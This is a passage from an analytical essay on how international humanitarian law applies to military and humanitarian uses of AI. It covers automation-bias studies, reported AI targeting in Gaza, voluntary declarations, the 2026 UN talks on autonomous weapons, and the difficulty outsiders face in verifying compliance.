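It is harder to say how they would judge a commander who knows the software's weaknesses, trusts the experts who tested it and approves the strike within seconds. Their definition refers to "one or more humans", so, like the 2022 chapter, it does not settle who must have the necessary understanding, and each person could assume that someone else had done the checking.

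### Facial recognition at an aid site

In *State Reliance on AI for Humanitarian Activities in Armed Conflict* (July 2026), Lewis and Wiheba apply the framework to relief work. They suggest that governments ask which obligations and humanitarian aims are at stake, which mental tasks these involve, what role the AI would play, whether relying on it would help or harm those aims, and whether a responsible human could still exercise sufficient cognitive agency.

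In one of Lewis and Wiheba's examples, officials want to stop people from collecting aid twice. An application compares each person's face with a database of those registered for relief and reports a match, a non-match or an uncertain result, which an official then reviews. IHL forbids adverse distinction in giving relief, so the State has to avoid discriminatory exclusions as well as fraud. Lewis and Wiheba ask whether a non-match would only prompt a further check or would in practice become the reason to refuse someone.

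If, to use invented numbers, 50,000 eligible people come for food and the application wrongly rejects 1 percent of them, officials who treat its results as final will turn away 500 hungry people whom they could have fed by checking the rejections. If the errors fall mostly on one ethnic group, the State may be discriminating even though no official meant to. Lewis and Wiheba also warn that the biometric data could later expose people to surveillance, detention or attack.

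They expect the responsible official to understand the application's limits and to be able to challenge its results. This is more explicit than the 2025 definition, which mentions awareness of the legal obligation but not of the tool. They still don't say how much cognitive agency is "sufficient". Sufficient agency is probably easier to achieve at an aid site than in targeting, because the official can check someone's papers or ask the neighbours, and can correct a wrongful refusal the next day.

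### How people treat advice from AI

Boutin doubts that operators can meet such a standard in targeting. She argues that AI processes so much data so quickly that people with formal power to reject its recommendations cannot genuinely evaluate them and tend to accept them, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

Holbrook, Holman, Clingo and colleagues (2024) tested something close to it in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Volunteers in a simulated drone mission briefly saw images of targets marked as enemies or civilians. They then identified one of the targets from memory and decided whether to fire. A robot gave its opinion, which the researchers had generated at random, and the volunteers could change their minds. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their decision in well over half of cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50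 percent, which is no better than guessing. The researchers had deliberately made the task uncertain, and the volunteers could not check the advice. The result therefore shows how readily people defer when they are unsure, but not how often trained officers do so.

Knowing more about AI may not steadily improve how people use its advice. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice described as coming from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This pattern raises doubts about whether a short training course can produce "sufficient understanding". But Horowitz and Kahn measured people's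 knowledge rather than assigning it at random, so their results do not prove that a short course would make officers more deferential to AI.

### Targeting systems in Gaza

The best-known reports of rubber-stamping in war come from Gaza. In an April 2024 article that Lewis and Sweeney cite, Yuval Abraham of *+972 Magazine* reported that, according to six Israeli intelligence officers, a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, and the main check was reportedly whether the person was male. The officers said the army also allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the early weeks of the war.

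The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition, and that officers assess the expected civilian harm and military advantage for each strike individually.

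If the officers' account is accurate, such approvals would fail Lewis and Sweeney's test, and a fixed allowance for civilian deaths would have replaced much of the judgement about what was excessive. If the military's account is accurate, its procedures could pass. The officers were anonymous and the military has not opened its records, so outsiders cannot easily tell which account is accurate. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* nonetheless says the reports from Gaza are hard to reconcile with claims that decision-support systems improve compliance with IHL.

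According to the sources in Abraham's article, the army knew from reviewing the system's output that about one in ten of its identifications was wrong. Across 37,000 names, that would be about 3,700 people. On this account, the officers understood an important fact about the tool's performance, but a 20-second check gave them almost no chance to act on it.

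## Whether responsible AI principles, existing law or a new treaty should set the terms

Lewis's preconditions do not specify how long an army officer must spend checking an AI recommendation. Someone has to supply such details, and governments disagree about whether to do so through voluntary principles, existing law or a new treaty.

Of the three options, Lewis says something specific only about responsible AI principles. He notes that "responsible AI" is not a term of art in international law, and suggests that the preconditions "ought to be taken into account in formulating notions of 'responsible AI'" for armed conflict. His proposal would give the phrase legal content. A defence ministry that called a system responsible would then be claiming, among other things, that its people had assessed whether each use was lawful and would be able to assess it again afterwards. The ministry could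 still add ethical commitments that go beyond the law. Lewis does not predict whether States will commit to the preconditions in practice, which he says depends on factors outside his chapter.

### What voluntary principles can do

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. It published a revised version that November. The Declaration is not legally binding.

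The best argument for such principles is that they can guide decisions made before an attack. By the time a lawyer looks at a target, engineers have already decided what the software records, which data it learned from, and whether the screen shows a probability or just a red box. IHL has few rules on these choices, although a bad one can make it nearly impossible to comply later. In the earlier example of the bombed clinic, a procurement official who insisted that the screen show the age of each database entry might have done more for the patients than a legal adviser on the day of the strike. In *Responsible by Design* (2025), the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an expert body that the Dutch government initiated, made the general case that armed forces should build legal and ethical responsibility into AI throughout a system's life.

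Principles are also easier to agree on. A State can endorse them without joining Additional Protocol I or waiting for its rivals.

The Declaration covers much of the same ground as Lewis's preconditions up to the moment of use, but very little of it afterwards:

| Task | Lewis's preconditions | Political Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Humans carry out the law | Use stays within a responsible human chain of command |
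| Understanding | The State's people sufficiently understand the tool in the circumstances | Training for those who use the tool or approve its use, including on automation bias |
| Before use | Assess the legality of each planned use | Legal reviews, rigorous testing and well-defined uses |
| During use | Impose the limits the law requires, and revise them if conditions change | Ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch systems off |
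| After use | Assess whether the use was lawful | No specific measure |
| Outside scrutiny | Outsiders can discern the use, attribute it and assess it | Methods and documentation open to audit by the State's own defence personnel |
| Breach | Help to bring about responsibility, including cessation and reparation | A general commitment to accountability, with no procedure or consequences |
| Bias and senior oversight | Not listed separately | Steps to reduce unintended bias, and senior oversight of high-consequence uses |

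A State could therefore carry out every measure in the Declaration and never investigate a strike. The Declaration's supporters can fairly reply that nobody meant it to replace the law of State responsibility. But then a State's endorsement is weak evidence that it respects international law in Lewis's sense, since half of what he means by respect is making it possible to hold someone responsible.

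Support for these texts has been uneven. Fifty-eight States had endorsed the Political Declaration by late 2024, and about sixty backed the "blueprint for action" from the second REAIM summit, held in Seoul that year. At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the closing declaration, and the United States and China did not.

### How the Pentagon changed what it means by the phrase

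The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, shows how much the meaning of "responsible AI" can change. In 2020 it adopted five ethical principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Traceability meant roughly that the relevant personnel should understand the technology and be able to audit its methods and data, which is close to some of what Lewis asks for.

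Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took a different position in a January 2026 AI strategy memorandum. In a passage on "clarifying" responsible AI, he rejected models with ideological "tuning" and called for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. He also ordered the department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts.

A department can make this change by memorandum because the phrase has no settled legal meaning, and Lewis's proposal would make such a change harder to defend. The new wording also relies more on the law. If legality is the only limit on a use, someone has to be able to tell whether the use is legal, and that requires most of what is on Lewis's first list.

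The memorandum led to a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its bans on military use of the models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while that case continued.

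The litigation concerned American procurement and constitutional law, not IHL. Anthropic had argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Lewis's second and fourth preconditions assign that kind of judgement to the State's own people. A supplier may know the model better than they do, but the limits it sets last only as long as the contract, and the army can buy from someone else.

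### The case for relying on existing law

IHL already binds every State that fights a war, whatever technology it uses. Lawyers who prefer to rely on it worry that principles partly restate the law in weaker language and so blur which parts are binding. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, for example, an attacker *must* call off a strike if the target turns out to be a clinic, whereas under the Political Declaration, States *should* have safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. An official who treated that safeguard as the modern version of the legal duty could overlook the duty when a system works exactly as its designers intended but is aimed at a clinic.

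The blurring can also happen in the other direction. Reducing unintended bias is a legal requirement in some settings, as with the ban on adverse distinction in humanitarian relief, but only good practice in others. A reader cannot tell from the Declaration when the law requires it, although the drafters did state that military use of AI must comply with applicable international law.

Lewis's method is close to this camp's, because he derives his preconditions from existing law, but he does not claim that existing law is good enough. In the 2022 chapter he treats that question, including whether the law adequately addresses ethical concerns about AI, as a separate debate and does not take a side.

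The weakness of relying on existing law is that each State mostly interprets it for itself. No article of IHL specifies how much human control an attack needs, so a commander who personally confirms every target and one who switches on a weapon and walks away could both claim to have used their judgement. In their work on cognitive agency, Lewis and Sweeney look for an answer in the existing rules, but they do not say how much control is enough.

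### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Supporters of a treaty want States to define that control. They have mostly pursued this through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members set up a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons in 2016. Lewis called the result an "enduring impasse" in the title of a 2020 article for *Just Security*. In the 2022 chapter, he said the main disagreement was whether States should adopt a concept such as "meaningful human control". He found their positions on the need for new law "seemingly irreconcilable" beyond some generic principles, but thought enough States might favour reform to pursue it outside the CCW.

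The experts made more progress after 2023, when CCW members told them to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. The Dutch chair wrote a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. In September 2025, 42 countries declared it a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

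Parts of the drafts came close to Lewis's preconditions. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that the text called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". The text also recognized that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines, which the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed in *Box V* (2026). In an August working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) defended two further provisions. One would prohibit the use of a lethal autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. The other would require such weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Anticipating effects is part of the assessment Lewis calls for before use. Traceability would help with the assessment he calls for afterwards, for which the Political Declaration has no specific measure.

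In their final report, adopted on 4 September 2026, the experts described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". This description would exclude the air force's ranking software as long as an officer approves each strike and a pilot carries it out. It would also exclude AI used in detention and logistics, so even a strong treaty based on it would cover only a fraction of the uses Lewis has in mind.

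The boundary of a weapon system is not entirely clear. In EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari writes that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". That wording would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The final wording requires only that the components operate together. The chair considered the two wordings equivalent, but Sari doubts that they are. In a modern network, the sensor that finds a target and the software that validates it may change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the new wording might therefore cover anything able to supply information for such an attack. If the air force connected its ranking software to autonomous drones, the software might become part of a weapon system and need a legal review under Article 36.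 Sari says it is unclear whether the experts intended this.

### What States decided in November 2026

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argued that the experts' report did not reflect all the progress they had made but was enough to start negotiations. The decision to start them lay with the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. A Peruvian ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had proposed fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years to produce a draft protocol by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution, and Løvold (2026) took this as evidence of broad support for international controls in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. During the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 States in favour of a binding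 instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single State can block a text. Magnus Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes the drafting in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). By Thursday evening delegates had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, the usual sign of disagreement. They were also debating whether the instrument should mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the text still provided for States to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three the text contained neither.

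The 128 parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributed the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel, and noted that the agreement left open whether future measures would be binding. Campaigners called the agreement watered down, but Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called it a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

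Both descriptions are defensible. In 2022 Lewis could report only a deadlock over whether new law was needed. States now have a mandate to write something, but they have not agreed that it will be law. According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), Thöni told AFP that the talks should work out which weapons IHL forbids and which ones States can merely regulate. Prohibitions may therefore still come up, though any party can veto the outcome.

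Løvold concludes that States serious about a treaty must now pursue it elsewhere, as Lewis had thought possible. Governments did this with anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s and cluster munitions in the 2000s, and agreed on bans without the United States or Russia. Such a treaty could define human control clearly, but it would not bind the countries whose systems cause the most concern. Its own members might also leave, as several European States recently left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

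### Whether outsiders could discover a violation

Whichever text sets the terms, people outside the armed forces need a way to check whether a State has kept to them. The "double black box" of technical opacity and military secrecy makes this difficult. Lewis notes that armed forces rarely reveal how the parts of a system depend on one another, and tend at most to reaffirm in general terms that their personnel respect the law.

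Outsiders need information about both the system and how it was used. If the air force published the code of its ranking system, they would still not know how old the database was or how long the officer looked at the screen. Even with a full account of the strike, nobody could say why the clinic ranked fourth if the air force had kept no record of the system's inputs. Secrecy also harms armies that behave well, since they cannot prove that their systems protect civilians. Lewis notes that outsiders cannot reliably test the claims of either critics or proponents.

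Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House lawyer, examines this problem in *The Double Black Box* (2025), a book about national-security AI in the United States. Congress, the courts and internal watchdogs already struggle to oversee secret programs, and she argues that AI makes this harder because the officials they question may not fully understand the systems. American rules on covert action require the President to approve an operation and notify congressional committees. One of her proposals is for Congress to require something similar for the riskiest uses of AI.

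This would get information out of the armed forces without making it public, and legislators could cut off a program's funding. It would do less for the outsiders on Lewis's second list, such as another government's lawyers or the judges of an international court, because a congressional committee has no duty to tell a foreign government why a bomb hit one of its clinics.

The Political Declaration does not fill this gap, because the only auditors it provides for are the State's own. Existing law offers a little more. The Geneva Conventions allow a party to a conflict to request an enquiry into an alleged violation, but the parties must agree on how to conduct it.

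International judges can sometimes work around secrecy. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships, and Britain had no direct proof that Albania knew about the mines. The International Court of Justice allowed Britain to rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence because Albania had exclusive control of the territory. A government could try the same approach with AI. If an air force repeatedly bombed buildings whose use had changed within the previous month, the pattern would point to an outdated database even if no outsider had seen the software. One bombed clinic would not establish a pattern, however, and the court required inferences that left no room for reasonable doubt. It can also hear a case only if both States have accepted its jurisdiction.

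A treaty could do the most, but only if States gave it some means of verification. A requirement that weapons be traceable would make an army keep records, but the army would not have to show them to anyone. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, lets members request short-notice inspections of one another's sites. Software is harder to inspect than a chemical plant, because an army can alter or copy it in minutes, and the version it shows inspectors may not be the one it used. Inspectors would learn more from tamper-evident logs of past operations, which an independent body could examine in confidence after a suspected violation. But to ask for the right logs, they would need to know that the army had used AI in the operation.
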